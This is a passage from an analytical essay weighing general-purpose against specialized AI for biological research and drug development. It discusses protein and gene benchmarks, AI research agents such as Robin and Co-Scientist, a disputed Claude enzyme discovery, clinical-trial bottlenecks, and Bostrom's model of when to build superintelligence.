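### Proteins and genes

Biology is the hardest test for general models because specialized systems have done so well there. Anyone can paste a protein sequence into a chatbot, since it is a string of letters, one for each amino acid, but until recently most researchers assumed that doing so would be pointless.

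*General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (Mungall and Joachimiak, 2026) tested four general models on protein annotation. One test used 20 working kinases, a type of enzyme, and altered versions in which a single amino acid that the enzyme needs had been changed. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon classed all 20 originals and none of the altered versions as active.

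A model could get this result by rejecting every sequence that looks slightly unfamiliar. To rule that out, Mungall and Joachimiak made similar changes to kinases and other enzymes at 58 positions with no known function. The two newer Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, classed all 58 altered proteins as active. When the change was at an important position in the same proteins, Fable 5.2 classed only 3 of 58 as active and Opus 5.5 only 8. The models were therefore responding to the position of the change, although nobody checked in a laboratory which altered enzymes still worked.

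For 12 proteins without a close relative among older published structures, Mungall and Joachimiak also had the models make rough predictions of structure: which parts form helices or strands, and which amino acids far apart in the sequence lie close together in the folded protein.

| | Helices and strands: correct | Distant contacts: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 76% | 37% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 69% | 28% |
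| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (an older model) | 54% | 8% |
| Simple guessing | 57% | 2% |

This is impressive for models that had no specialized tools and no related sequences to compare. But no model correctly named the function of more than 5 of the 12 proteins, and the wrong answers were worded as confidently as the right ones. Mungall and Joachimiak did not run AlphaFold on the same proteins. AlphaFold's task is also much harder, since it must place nearly every atom, while the chatbots only had to list about 20 pairs of amino acids.

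The PG-LLM benchmark, which Mungall and Joachimiak summarize, compares the two kinds of system directly. It tested thirteen general models on 276 lists of protein variants, which they had to rank by how well each variant performed in a laboratory test. The best general model beat most of the specialized predictors that use the sequence alone, but the leading specialized predictor beat all thirteen general models. The general models had no tools, related sequences or structures, but they had a written description of each laboratory test, which a sequence-only predictor can't read. Each side therefore had some information that the other lacked.

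General models may have improved at these tasks partly because they were trained on the data used for specialized models. In "Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale", Xinming Tu and Leo Tianlai Chen found that Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could predict the next amino acid in little-studied proteins about as well as dedicated protein models. They found little or no such ability in the models they tested from other companies. Mungall and Joachimiak repeated part of the test and got lower scores (41% for Fable 5.2, compared with nearly 59%), but Fable 5.2 still predicted real sequences much better than shuffled ones. Unlike Tu and Chen, they draw no conclusion about how Anthropic trained the models.

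General models have a clearer lead in predicting which genes matter in an experiment. In a genetic screen, scientists disable or alter thousands of genes to see which ones affect, for example, whether a cell survives. Genentech's *Benchmark leaderboard* gives results from AssayBench, in which AI systems rank the genes for a given screen. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 came first, ahead of language models and agents designed for biology and a neural network trained specifically to predict which genes are relevant. But ranking genes by how often they turn up in screens was surprisingly competitive, so part of the task may only require knowing which genes tend to matter.

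A general model can also operate the specialized ones. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, gave Claude instructions for designing proteins that attach to a chosen target. Claude ran the project and could use specialized deep-learning programs to generate structures, design sequences and predict how they would fold. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports success against 14 of 15 targets, with 22 to 35% of the designs binding, compared with the 10 to 15% that it calls typical today. The typical rates come from other projects, which may have had harder targets, and Anthropic was testing its own product. In any case, the figures compare how well Claude and human experts use specialized programs.

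### Where each kind of system does better

In most of the results, general models do better when the task consists of text or code, and specialized systems do better when the data are physical measurements.

| Task | Better result | What differed besides generality |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical olympiads, 2024 and 2025 | General models | Year, problems and computing power |
| IOI 2024 programming problems | General model (o3) | Age and amount of training |
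| Questions about HIV treatment | Mostly general models | How much reasoning each had learned |
| Doctors' real questions | Specialized service (OpenEvidence) | Design of the product and its sources |
| Ranking protein variants | Leading specialized predictor | The information each received |
| Ranking genes in a screen | General models | Size, and knowledge from published papers |

Doctors' questions are an exception, since the specialized service did better on them even though they are text. The gene screens are a partial exception. They are laboratory experiments, but scientists have written so much about individual genes that a model trained on the literature can often predict the outcome.

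General models do well if their training data contained the knowledge a task needs and if a computer can check the answers. Automatic checking lets developers have the model practise millions of times. These two conditions explain the results better than the difference between text and measurements. Mathematics and programming meet both, since Lean can check proofs and hidden tests can check code. Doctors' questions meet the first, but no program can reliably check whether medical advice is good. In protein science, a computer can compare predictions with laboratory results, but older chatbots were probably trained without most of the data.

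If this explanation is right, the specialized systems' lead in biology could shrink as developers give general models more laboratory data. The gap between Opus 4.6 and the newer Claude models suggests this can happen quickly. However, a general model that catches up this way depends on the same expensive data as the specialized system, and equal performance is not a reason to replace one with the other.

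The evidence is thinnest for images and measurements that are hard to write down as text. None of these studies compared a chatbot with GraphCast on weather forecasting or with a mammography system on breast scans. Specialized AI has a strong record on both tasks, but only in comparisons with physics-based forecasts and human radiologists. This may be enough for the necessity test, because developers who want to justify general AI by better forecasts or screening would have to show that it improves on existing specialized systems. In mathematics, the burden is on critics who want to give up general models to name a specialized system that can match them.

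## Research work that may require a general system

Most of the comparisons between specialized and general systems used tasks that someone had already chosen and knew how to grade. Research rarely starts with such a task. Defenders of general AI can accept that specialized systems predict protein structures and the weather better than chatbots do, and still argue that cures depend on other work that only a general system can do.

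### Five jobs in research

The argument combines claims about five different jobs, and evidence about one is often of little use in judging the others. Research on dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness, is an example.

Someone has to choose a question specific enough for a specialized system to work on. A computer program can be scored on "find a drug that helps cells at the back of the eye clear away waste", but not on "cure this blindness". The system can search for such a drug only after somebody has decided that waste is the problem.

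Someone also has to connect findings from different fields. The right drug for a disease may be one that doctors already prescribe for another, and the evidence for it may be in papers that no single specialist reads.

Many research problems have little data to learn from. AlphaFold learned from a huge archive of known protein structures, but no similar archive exists of drugs that cure a given rare disease. A system with some knowledge of chemistry, genetics and medicine might instead reason from related cases, as a doctor does with an unfamiliar illness.

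Research involves planning experiments, noticing when one has failed for an interesting reason, and deciding whether to change it or give up. It also involves deciding which specialized tools are worth building, and building one is expensive if the training data has to be collected first.

The case for a general system is strongest when these research tasks depend on each other. A surprising experimental result can change which question is worth asking, and the new question may need a different tool. A single system that understood the whole project could move from one task to the next in minutes, while someone would have to transfer results between specialized systems.

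But scientists already do all five jobs. An AGI that only matched the best scientists would not choose better questions than they do, so its advantage would have to come from being faster, cheaper or available in millions of copies. A superintelligent system might choose better questions, but it would also be harder to control.

### Gwern's argument about systems that act

Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that passive systems will always lose to agents. Branwen uses "tool AI" more narrowly than Aguirre does, for systems that only provide information and leave every action to people. He argues partly that customers will prefer agents, but his claim that a system that can act will also learn and reason better matters more for research.

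His reason is that learning involves many choices. A neural network can choose which part of an image to focus on and how long to compute before it answers. During training, a system can choose which examples to study next, since it learns more from some than from others. It can also choose its next experiment. When a laboratory compares ten drugs, for example, an adaptive plan usually finds the best one sooner than a fixed plan that gives each drug the same number of tests, because it soon drops the clearly worse drugs and uses the remaining tests on the close contenders.

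Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can do whatever a passive system does, because it can choose to only answer questions, and that it will do better wherever acting helps. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also doesn't show how large the agent's advantage is. It may be small for a task like AlphaFold's, where the data already exist and people want only a prediction.

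This argument is much more about autonomy than generality, because a specialized system can also choose its own experiments. In 2010, *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* described one that joined laboratory robots to software that formed hypotheses, tested them and used the results to form new ones. According to *The more you automate, the less you see*, a Robot Scientist independently identified the functions of genes in yeast metabolism long before ChatGPT existed. So planning experiments doesn't always require a general system, at least when people have already narrowed down the kinds of hypothesis worth testing.

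Many of Gwern's examples are also harmless. Choosing which training examples to study, for instance, is very different from acting in the world without supervision. Someone could accept that such choices make AI more intelligent and still want people to approve any action with serious consequences.

### Robin and a treatment for blindness

Researchers asked Robin, a team of language-model agents from the research organization FutureHouse, to find possible treatments for dry macular degeneration. Robin reviewed 551 papers in 30 minutes, the Hindustan Times reports, and proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear waste. People tested several of its suggested drugs in cells. Robin then analysed the results and suggested more drugs, including ripasudil, which The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* describes as an approved glaucoma drug in Japan. Of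 the compounds tested, ripasudil increased waste clearance the most, according to the preprint *Robin* (2025).

Robin therefore did some of the work that defenders of general AI have in mind. It turned a disease into a question a laboratory could test, and it connected a glaucoma drug to a different eye disease. But other researchers had already suggested drugs of the same class for the wet form of macular degeneration, and *Robin* describes the system as combining insights already in the literature.

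People chose the disease and did the laboratory work. Experts also had to write careful instructions before Robin's data-analysis agent gave reliable results. Nobody yet knows whether ripasudil preserves the sight of patients with dry macular degeneration. It helped cells in a dish clear more waste, which is only a first sign that it might.

### Biomni and the Ginkgo experiment

Biomni, an AI agent from Stanford University, helps biologists with many kinds of work. It combines hundreds of databases, software packages and other tools, according to Anthropic's *accelerating scientific research*. In one example from the Hindustan Times, it processed 458 files of wearable-sensor data in under an hour, a job the researchers estimated would take a person about 60 hours. Biomni also designed the DNA pieces and laboratory steps for a gene-cloning experiment, which scientists then completed successfully.

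If the estimate is right, Biomni saves scientists a lot of time. But in both examples people had already decided what they wanted, so neither provides much evidence about choosing questions.

Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs automated laboratories, gave an OpenAI system more control. The AI suggested recipes for making a protein in a test mixture, Ginkgo's robots tried them, and the AI used the results to suggest better ones. After six rounds and more than 36,000 reaction conditions, the estimated cost per gram of protein was 40% below the study's benchmark, according to the same Hindustan Times column.

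This is the kind of learning through action that Gwern had in mind. But a specialized program can also adjust a recipe to improve a single number, such as cost per gram. The 40% reduction is relative to an earlier cost. The experiment didn't compare the system with a specialized program that used the same robots for the same six rounds, so it is good evidence for automated laboratories but weak evidence that they need a general model.

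### Google's Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist has had more varied tests. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a scientist states a goal in ordinary language and several agents work on it. Some propose hypotheses, some criticize them, and others compare and rewrite them. Co-Scientist ranks the hypotheses with Elo ratings, which chess organizations use to rank players by wins and losses.

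The team first looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists saw 30 of Co-Scientist's top candidates and selected five for testing, three of which worked against leukaemia cells in a dish. In a harder test, Co-Scientist had to propose drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer, without expert feedback. The experts picked three of its suggestions, and one, KIRA6, worked.

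KIRA6 might, at best, suit some leukaemia patients. It affected one type of leukaemia cell at about an eighteenth of the concentration that affected non-cancerous cells, which is promising because a drug has to harm the cancer more than the patient. But two of the other three leukaemia cell types needed roughly five and ten times more KIRA6 than the non-cancerous cells did.

Co-Scientist also made a connection between fields. When asked for ways to treat liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver, it proposed three targets and drugs to act on them. Two of the drugs reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells. One of these, vorinostat, is an approved cancer drug.

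Co-Scientist's most striking result came from microbiology. A research group had discovered how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, spread among different species of bacteria. Because the group hadn't published the answer, it used the question to test Co-Scientist. Within two days, the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched the group's finding that the DNA uses the tails of different viruses to get into new hosts.

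This is good evidence that a general model can find an answer that experts consider important. It is much weaker evidence that a general model can identify a question worth asking, because the researchers had already spent time learning that this one was worth asking and had an answer.

Gottweis and colleagues also asked experts to rank the outputs of four AI systems on 11 research problems, with 1 as the best rank. Co-Scientist came first with an average of 2.36, but random ranking would give each system an average of about 2.5, so the experts' preference was slight. The other three systems were ordinary language models from late 2024 and early 2025. With so few problems, it is hard to tell how much Co-Scientist's arrangement of agents improves on the underlying model.

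### The disputed enzyme discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic made a stronger claim in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, which says that Claude found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. They first noticed it as a strange repeating pattern in bacterial DNA, so a similar pattern elsewhere could be important.

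In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues give a good reason to use a general model for this search. Public databases contain billions of protein sequences and double in size every four years. Conventional programs sort the sequences by features listed in advance, so they miss any oddity that isn't on the list. A human expert might notice it, but no expert can look through that much data.

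Anthropic's scientists told Claude to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours, according to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*. The agents identified more than 200,000 of the enzymes, examined about 3,500 candidates more closely and chose the 20 most promising. One agent noticed a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the gene for one enzyme. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps and searched the literature for earlier descriptions.

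Human scientists did the laboratory work, which showed that the repeats produce a set of short RNAs. Nobody knows what the system does, and the work has not been peer reviewed. Goel (2026) points out in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that biologists had seen the enzyme before. The claimed discovery is the repeats and a partner gene next to them.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the claim. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched the team's work. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he calls Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding." He had put drafts of his dissertation and other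 unpublished material into his private Claude account.

Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work. He thinks information about it may have reached the model through training, but he finds it more plausible that the search involved more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

Both explanations would weaken the case for general AI. If Claude had learned about the repeats in training, it may have recognized them rather than discovered them. If Anthropic's scientists steered the search towards a promising area, they partly chose the question themselves. Yoon and colleagues have records showing that Claude found the pattern by reading the DNA directly. The records are evidence that no human pointed out the pattern at that moment, but they cannot show what Claude had learned earlier or how much the scientists' choice of enzyme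 helped.

Outside experts disagree about how much this matters. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London, quoted by Scripps News, calls it "a real shift" for an AI to judge for itself what is interesting in the data. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin thinks AI is good at finding rare items in large amounts of data but not at imaginative breakthroughs, and notes that four of the six researchers behind the paper are senior molecular biologists. They could both be right, since finding rare items is valuable when the amount of data doubles every four years, even if experts had to choose which data to search.

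Mestre's objection also does not show that biologists can manage without general models, because he used Claude extensively for his own research.

| Case | What the AI did | What people did | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | Proposed a mechanism and drugs, analysed results | Chose the disease, tested the drugs, wrote instructions for the analysis | Better waste clearance in cells |
| Biomni | Analysed data, designed a cloning experiment | Set the tasks, did the laboratory work | Less time spent on analysis, one successful experiment |
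| Ginkgo and OpenAI | Suggested recipes and improved them | Built the robotic laboratory | Estimated cost 40% below a benchmark |
| Co-Scientist | Proposed and ranked hypotheses | Set the goals, chose candidates, ran experiments | Effects in cells and miniature livers |
| Enzyme search | Searched the data, noticed the repeats | Chose the type of enzyme, did the laboratory work | A pattern of unknown function, with disputed originality |

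People set the goal in every case. In the biological searches, they also ran the experiments, which usually show whether an idea is right.

### Two papers that the judges rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how agents do research with less human involvement. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers about AI, one question per agent. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as if it were a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

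Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and paid access to processors for experiments. Both agents did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, repaired crashed computers and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors scored the papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents started with hypotheses much like those of the original authors, but they failed because they gave up on the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, objected that the other agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work.

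The agents could also ask AI reviewers for criticism, and the reviewers raised many of the same problems that the human judges later did. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats to their findings instead of redesigning the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and got similar results. Their sample is still very small. The judges also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Developers have since released stronger models, so the results may already be out of date.

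Even so, this is the best of these tests of whether agents can plan experiments and change course, because nobody corrected their bad decisions. In the Co-Scientist tests, experts chose which hypotheses to test experimentally. This difference suggests that expert judgment was an important part of Co-Scientist's success, although biology and AI research differ enough that other explanations are possible.

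The rejections are a reason to keep scientists in charge, but not a reason to prefer specialized AI, since no specialized system could have attempted either paper. A defender of AGI could answer that AGI would, by definition, have the judgment that today's models lack. But that argument depends on a system that does not exist, and scientists can already exercise that judgment.

### Whether scientists can supply the generality

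Aguirre says in Keep The Future Human that scientists need better instruments, not digital replacements. This is also a reply to the argument that some research may require a general system. Scientists would supply the general intelligence by choosing the questions and judging the results, and AI would do the parts that people do slowly or badly.

The reply fails if research is held back by a shortage of scientists' attention. *Biomni* argues that it is, because the demand for expert researchers far exceeds the supply, leaving much valuable data unused. With the DNA databases, for example, better tools for predicting proteins would not help if nobody had time to notice which proteins were strange.

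Gwern makes a related point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to dominate the total time. If a person accounts for half the time a process takes, making everything else instantaneous can only double its speed.

Replacing the people who make research decisions speeds up a project more when the other steps are fast. Suppose a project takes 100 days: 20 for reading and analysing data, 10 for deciding what to do, and 70 for laboratory work. An AI that did the reading and analysis instantly would cut the project to 80 days, and replacing the human decision-makers would save only another 10. But if robots also cut the laboratory work to 10 days, the project would take 20 days with human decisions and 10 without them, so replacing the people would double its speed.

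Much of biology seems closer to the first situation. Gottweis and colleagues say that testing Co-Scientist's hypotheses on a large scale was infeasible because the experiments take too much time and money. Scripps News also quotes Yuval Elani of Imperial College London, who says robots are not close to doing the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost instinctively. Until they can, an artificial scientist would often have to wait for the same laboratory as a human one. Mathematics and programming have no such delay, so human attention is more likely to be the limit there.

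People find it harder to coordinate across fields. A liver specialist whose research might benefit from a cancer drug has to know that the drug exists, or know whom to ask. Larger teams help, but they need meetings and money, and no team has read everything. A general-purpose model is trained on text from almost every field, which makes it unusually good at suggesting which experts or sources to consult.

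Scientists with specialized tools would often fail as an alternative under the strict reading of the necessity test, because they would be slower or more expensive at searching huge databases and connecting distant fields. They might pass under the moderate reading, since scientists made such connections long before language models existed. Scientists who also have a chatbot are a much stronger alternative, and Aguirre's proposal allows this combination.

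### Whether a collection of services can supply it

The engineer Eric Drexler gave a different reply in 2019, arguing that developers could build many AI services, each with a limited job, such as translating a text, designing a molecule or checking a calculation. Some services would help develop new ones, so the collection could expand to cover almost any task without anyone having to build a single general agent with its own goals. Drexler doesn't dismiss worries about agents, and *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later passage in which he writes that he assumes their importance.

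Something has to decide which service to use and what to do with its output. *The next paradigm in bioinformatics* describes how this might work in a search for existing drugs that could treat spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease of the nerves that control muscles. A supervising agent breaks the goal into steps. One agent searches the medical literature, another collects data on gene activity, and the results are compared with drug databases.

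The supervisor has to understand a goal in ordinary language, know roughly what each tool can do, and plan the steps. These are general-purpose skills, so a supervisor that handled any disease would need to be fairly general. A fixed program could follow the same steps for every disease, but it would miss whatever its designers had not expected, which is the weakness Yoon and colleagues found in conventional searches. The Robot Scientist did not need a general supervisor because people had kept its subject narrow.

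AI agents described as specialized can still depend on a general system. Gottweis and colleagues call Co-Scientist's agents specialized, but all of them run on Gemini, a general-purpose model, with different instructions. AlphaFold, a weather model and a mammography system, by contrast, are each trained for a particular task.

Drexler is probably right that research doesn't need one agent to do everything, but a broad collection of services seems to need at least one general component, or a person in that role. That component doesn't have to be an AGI. A scientist could approve its plan at each step, and it could be much weaker at predicting proteins than the programs it uses. Keep The Future Human proposes systems like this, which are general and capable as a whole but have no component that comes close to AGI.

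Anthropic's protein-design project, in which Claude used specialized programs, came close to this arrangement, though with little supervision. Two outside laboratories tested the designs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. The share that worked ranged from 0% for some targets to 90% for others. Anthropic writes in *Claude accelerates protein design* that it would expect better results if expert protein designers guided Claude.

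The project's success doesn't show that Claude could have done the work without the specialized programs, or that the programs needed Claude. The same is true of Biomni, which depends on hundreds of existing tools. To find out what the general model contributes, researchers could give the same programs and budget to Claude alone, to human experts alone, and to experts working with Claude. If the experts alone did nearly as well, specialized AI would be a strong alternative for protein design. If only the teams with Claude did well, that would be a good reason to keep general-purpose models, but developers would still have to explain why the work requires AGI.

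## How far any AI can shorten the path to new treatments

Scientists who find a promising molecule with a specialized program, a chatbot or both still have to show that it helps patients, which usually takes years. If most of the delay comes after discovery, even a far more intelligent system would bring cures only slightly sooner. Choosing less capable, specialized AI would then sacrifice little.

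### The argument that intelligence is not the bottleneck

Javorsky (2026) argues in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* that the real obstacles to cures are time, data, incentives and regulation, and that technology companies are wrong to assume the obstacle is a lack of intelligence. She is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that criticizes the race to superintelligence.

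A trial must last long enough for the disease it studies to progress. COVID vaccines took only nine months, but Javorsky points out that COVID lasts about two weeks, whereas chronic diseases develop over decades. The data available for training AI are also poor. Hospitals designed their electronic records for billing, and up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate. An AI system trained on these records and findings will learn their errors too.

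Some drugs that work never reach patients because nobody can make money from them. Doctors have to use new antibiotics sparingly to keep bacteria from becoming resistant, so companies sell few of them. Marcus repeats Javorsky's example of the cancer drug tanespimycin, which was hard to produce and whose patent was about to expire. Regulation can also block useful drugs. A drug that works very well in 30% of patients may fail a trial that measures the average effect on everyone.

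Javorsky also cites estimates that medical knowledge was doubling every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020, yet she says cancer deaths and new drug approvals have stayed largely flat. This historical evidence is weaker than the rest of her argument. The number of publications is a poor measure of how well anyone understands disease, and she overstates the stagnation. The age-adjusted death rate from cancer in the United States has fallen by about a third since 1991. But progress has been much slower than the growth in publications, and some cancers have seen hardly any. Five-year survival for cancer of the oesophagus, which killed Javorsky's father, rose from about 20% to 21.9% in 14 years.

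Marcus agrees with much of the essay but thinks Javorsky plays down how much the right algorithm matters and how far away it is. He expects that beating cancer will take both economic reform and "deeper forms of artificial intelligence" that can reason about chemistry, physics and biology. The oncologist Vinay Prasad, replying to a newspaper article that blamed trial bureaucracy, also says the science is still lacking. For some diseases, scientists know the target but no drug can reach it, and for others, healthy tissue has the same target.

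Better ideas could solve these problems, so intelligence must be at least part of the bottleneck. Javorsky's claim that biology has no simple rules from which anyone could calculate a cure can support either side. It means that scientists need more measurements, as she says, but also that anyone who could interpret those measurements better would have a great advantage.

### A drug that takes twelve years

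Suppose a new drug takes 12 years to develop, 4 for discovery and 8 for trials. If specialized AI made discovery five times faster, discovery would take 0.8 years and the total would fall to 8.8 years. If general AI made discovery a hundred times faster, it would take 0.04 years, but the total would only fall to 8.04 years because trials would still take 8 years.

General AI is twenty times faster than specialized AI at discovery, but patients get the drug only about nine months sooner. Even if discovery were instant, the 8 years of trials would remain. Specialized AI still fails the strict reading of the necessity test, because nine months is a real difference. It would probably pass the moderate reading, since it provides 3.2 of the 3.96 years that general AI would save.

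The example assumes that AI speeds up discovery and changes nothing else. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, expects it to do more. According to Realtid's *Novartis vd*, a Swedish report on his November 2026 interview with the Financial Times, he says AI can already cut up to two years from an early phase that normally takes about four. He expects the average time to develop a drug to fall from 12 years to 8 within a decade. He also hopes that the share of drugs that succeed after entering human studies will rise from 8% to 12%.

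If early research accounts for at most two of the four years saved, at least two must come from later stages, including trials. The higher success rate would also produce 50% more approved drugs from the same number of candidates. These gains would be a major improvement, but far from a cure for most diseases within ten years. Narasimhan rejects the forecast of such a cure because, he estimates, scientists understand only about 5% of what happens in the human body. He sits on Anthropic's board, so he has a reason to favor AI, but he also runs a company whose business depends on drugs being hard to develop. His own forecast doesn't separate specialized AI from general AI.

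Few AI-discovered drugs have completed enough trials to test his hope. Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed such drugs in 2024 and found that 80–90% passed phase I, which mainly tests safety, compared with a historical rate of roughly half. In phase II, which looks for signs that a drug works, about 40% passed, close to the industry's usual rate, but this figure comes from only ten drugs. If the pattern holds, AI has become better at designing safe molecules than at choosing which part of a disease to attack.

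### How better understanding could speed up trials

Amodei considered the bottleneck argument before Javorsky made it. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much progress each extra bit of intelligence brings and what else runs short once intelligence is plentiful. The Korea Times column cites his example of particle physicists, who might not gain much from more intelligence because they have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. The column adds the example of the Manhattan Project, which brought some of the world's best physicists to Los Alamos. The laboratory accounted for only 4% of the project's cost, while 80% went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium.

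Amodei lists slow experiments, missing data, complexity, human rules and the laws of physics as limits on what intelligence can do. But he thinks intelligence can gradually overcome many of them, for example through better experiments. He also argues that trials are slow partly because most drugs work only slightly, so researchers need many patients to tell the benefit from chance. A trial of a drug with twice the effect usually needs only about a quarter as many patients.

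Kymriah, a treatment for a severe blood cancer, supports both sides. In relapsed or resistant cases, only 10 to 20% of patients used to survive five years. Asimov Press reports that 82% of those treated in a phase II trial went into complete remission, and that five-year survival rose to about 55–60%. Because the effect was so large, US regulators granted accelerated approval on the basis of that trial, without waiting for phase III. But the approval followed nearly two decades of clinical studies, in which researchers had to learn from many patients before they had a treatment that worked so well.

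Better measurements could shorten trials too. Instead of waiting to see how long patients live, researchers can sometimes use a surrogate biomarker, an early sign such as a substance in the blood that predicts the later outcome. Javorsky calls finding reliable ones "the highest-leverage technical problem in medicine" and thinks they could reduce decade-long trials to a few years. Researchers first have to show that the early sign predicts what happens to patients, which requires long studies or good records of old ones. Some Alzheimer's drugs clear amyloid but barely slow patients' decline, which shows that a plausible biomarker can be a very poor guide to whether a drug helps. Anthony Magit, a surgeon who helps oversee research ethics at UC San Diego, warns that a trial lasting weeks may also miss effects that take years to appear.

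The most ambitious possibility is to replace some trials with predictions. Flash.gr's *Η Novartis καταρρίπτει την αισιοδοξία της Anthropic* reports that Narasimhan told the Financial Times AI could "unlock" a huge acceleration if regulators came to trust its predictions of how a drug behaves in people and eased their requirements. He still expects companies to test new drugs on animals and people.

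Raising the success rate may matter more than speed, because the number of trials is limited. Suppose a country has the patients, doctors and money to put 100 drugs through trials, and 10% succeed, giving it 10 new drugs. If better understanding raises the success rate to 20%, it gets 20 new drugs from the same number of trials. If the number of candidates rose a hundredfold instead, most of them would be left waiting for a trial.

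| Invented case | Years for one drug | Approved drugs per 100 in trials |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12 | 10 |
| Discovery 5 times faster | 8.8 | 10 |
| Discovery 100 times faster | 8.04 | 10 |
| Discovery 5 times faster, success rate doubled | 8.8 | 20 |
| Discovery 5 times faster, success rate doubled, trials twice as fast | 4.8 | 20 |

Faster trials would also free each place sooner, so in the last case the country could approve about four times as many drugs a year as it does without AI.

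This is a strong reply to Javorsky, but it favours general AI only if general AI is better at raising success rates or shortening trials. Specialized systems can do some of this work. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, Javorsky cites models that predict whether a new compound will be toxic after training on large collections of compounds whose effects on people are known. She says small companies and universities are building such tools.

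Choosing the right target is harder to turn into a score, and the phase II results suggest that AI has helped least here. General AI might also have an advantage in such open-ended work. Nobody has good evidence of how much either kind of AI would raise the success rate, but if specialized AI raised it to 15% and general AI to 20%, specialized AI would deliver three-quarters as many new drugs. That shortfall would matter much more than losing nine months on one drug.

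### The people who cannot wait

An AI approach's effectiveness depends partly on how soon it produces cures, because a cure can't help a patient who has already died. In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre calls the longer wait for cures "a real cost", but argues that medical advances would be of little use if AI caused a global conflict or the collapse of society. Under his plan to wait for safe AGI, people who are young and healthy could still benefit from it later, but someone with advanced cancer may not live that long.

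Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues from the standpoint of people alive now. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence isn't safe either. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

In his simplest model, people have on average 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old and they live about 1,400 more years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Building it immediately raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance of disaster, so the risk must be below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to those 40, the limit would be about 33%.

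Launching later is also an option, since safety research may reduce the risk while people wait. Bostrom's next model gives the best waiting time as ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)] ÷ *r*. Here *p* is the risk at the start, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best not to wait. Roughly, waiting another year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of disaster by more than people's risk of dying from other causes during that year.

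The table applies the formula to four cases in which safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| Risk of disaster at the start | Years of life left after success | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,400 | None |
| 20% | 1,400 | About 8 months |
| 50% | 1,400 | About 9 years |
| 20% | 60 | About 11 years |

How long to wait depends heavily on the size of the expected medical benefit. At a 20% risk, someone who expects superintelligence to end ageing should wait only a few months, while someone who expects it to add 20 years of life should wait more than a decade. Narasimhan's forecast is a reason to doubt the 1,400-year figure, although he was not talking about superintelligence.

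The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year. The real number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. The average person may have 40 years left, but most people's deaths are decades away, so the best wait would often be longer under a more realistic model.

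Bostrom accepts that his argument becomes weaker still if specialized AI can improve medicine in the meantime. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he says, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence. The death rate would stay at today's level for the first five years and be a tenth of that for the other 45, so about as many people would die during the wait as in 9.5 years at present rates.

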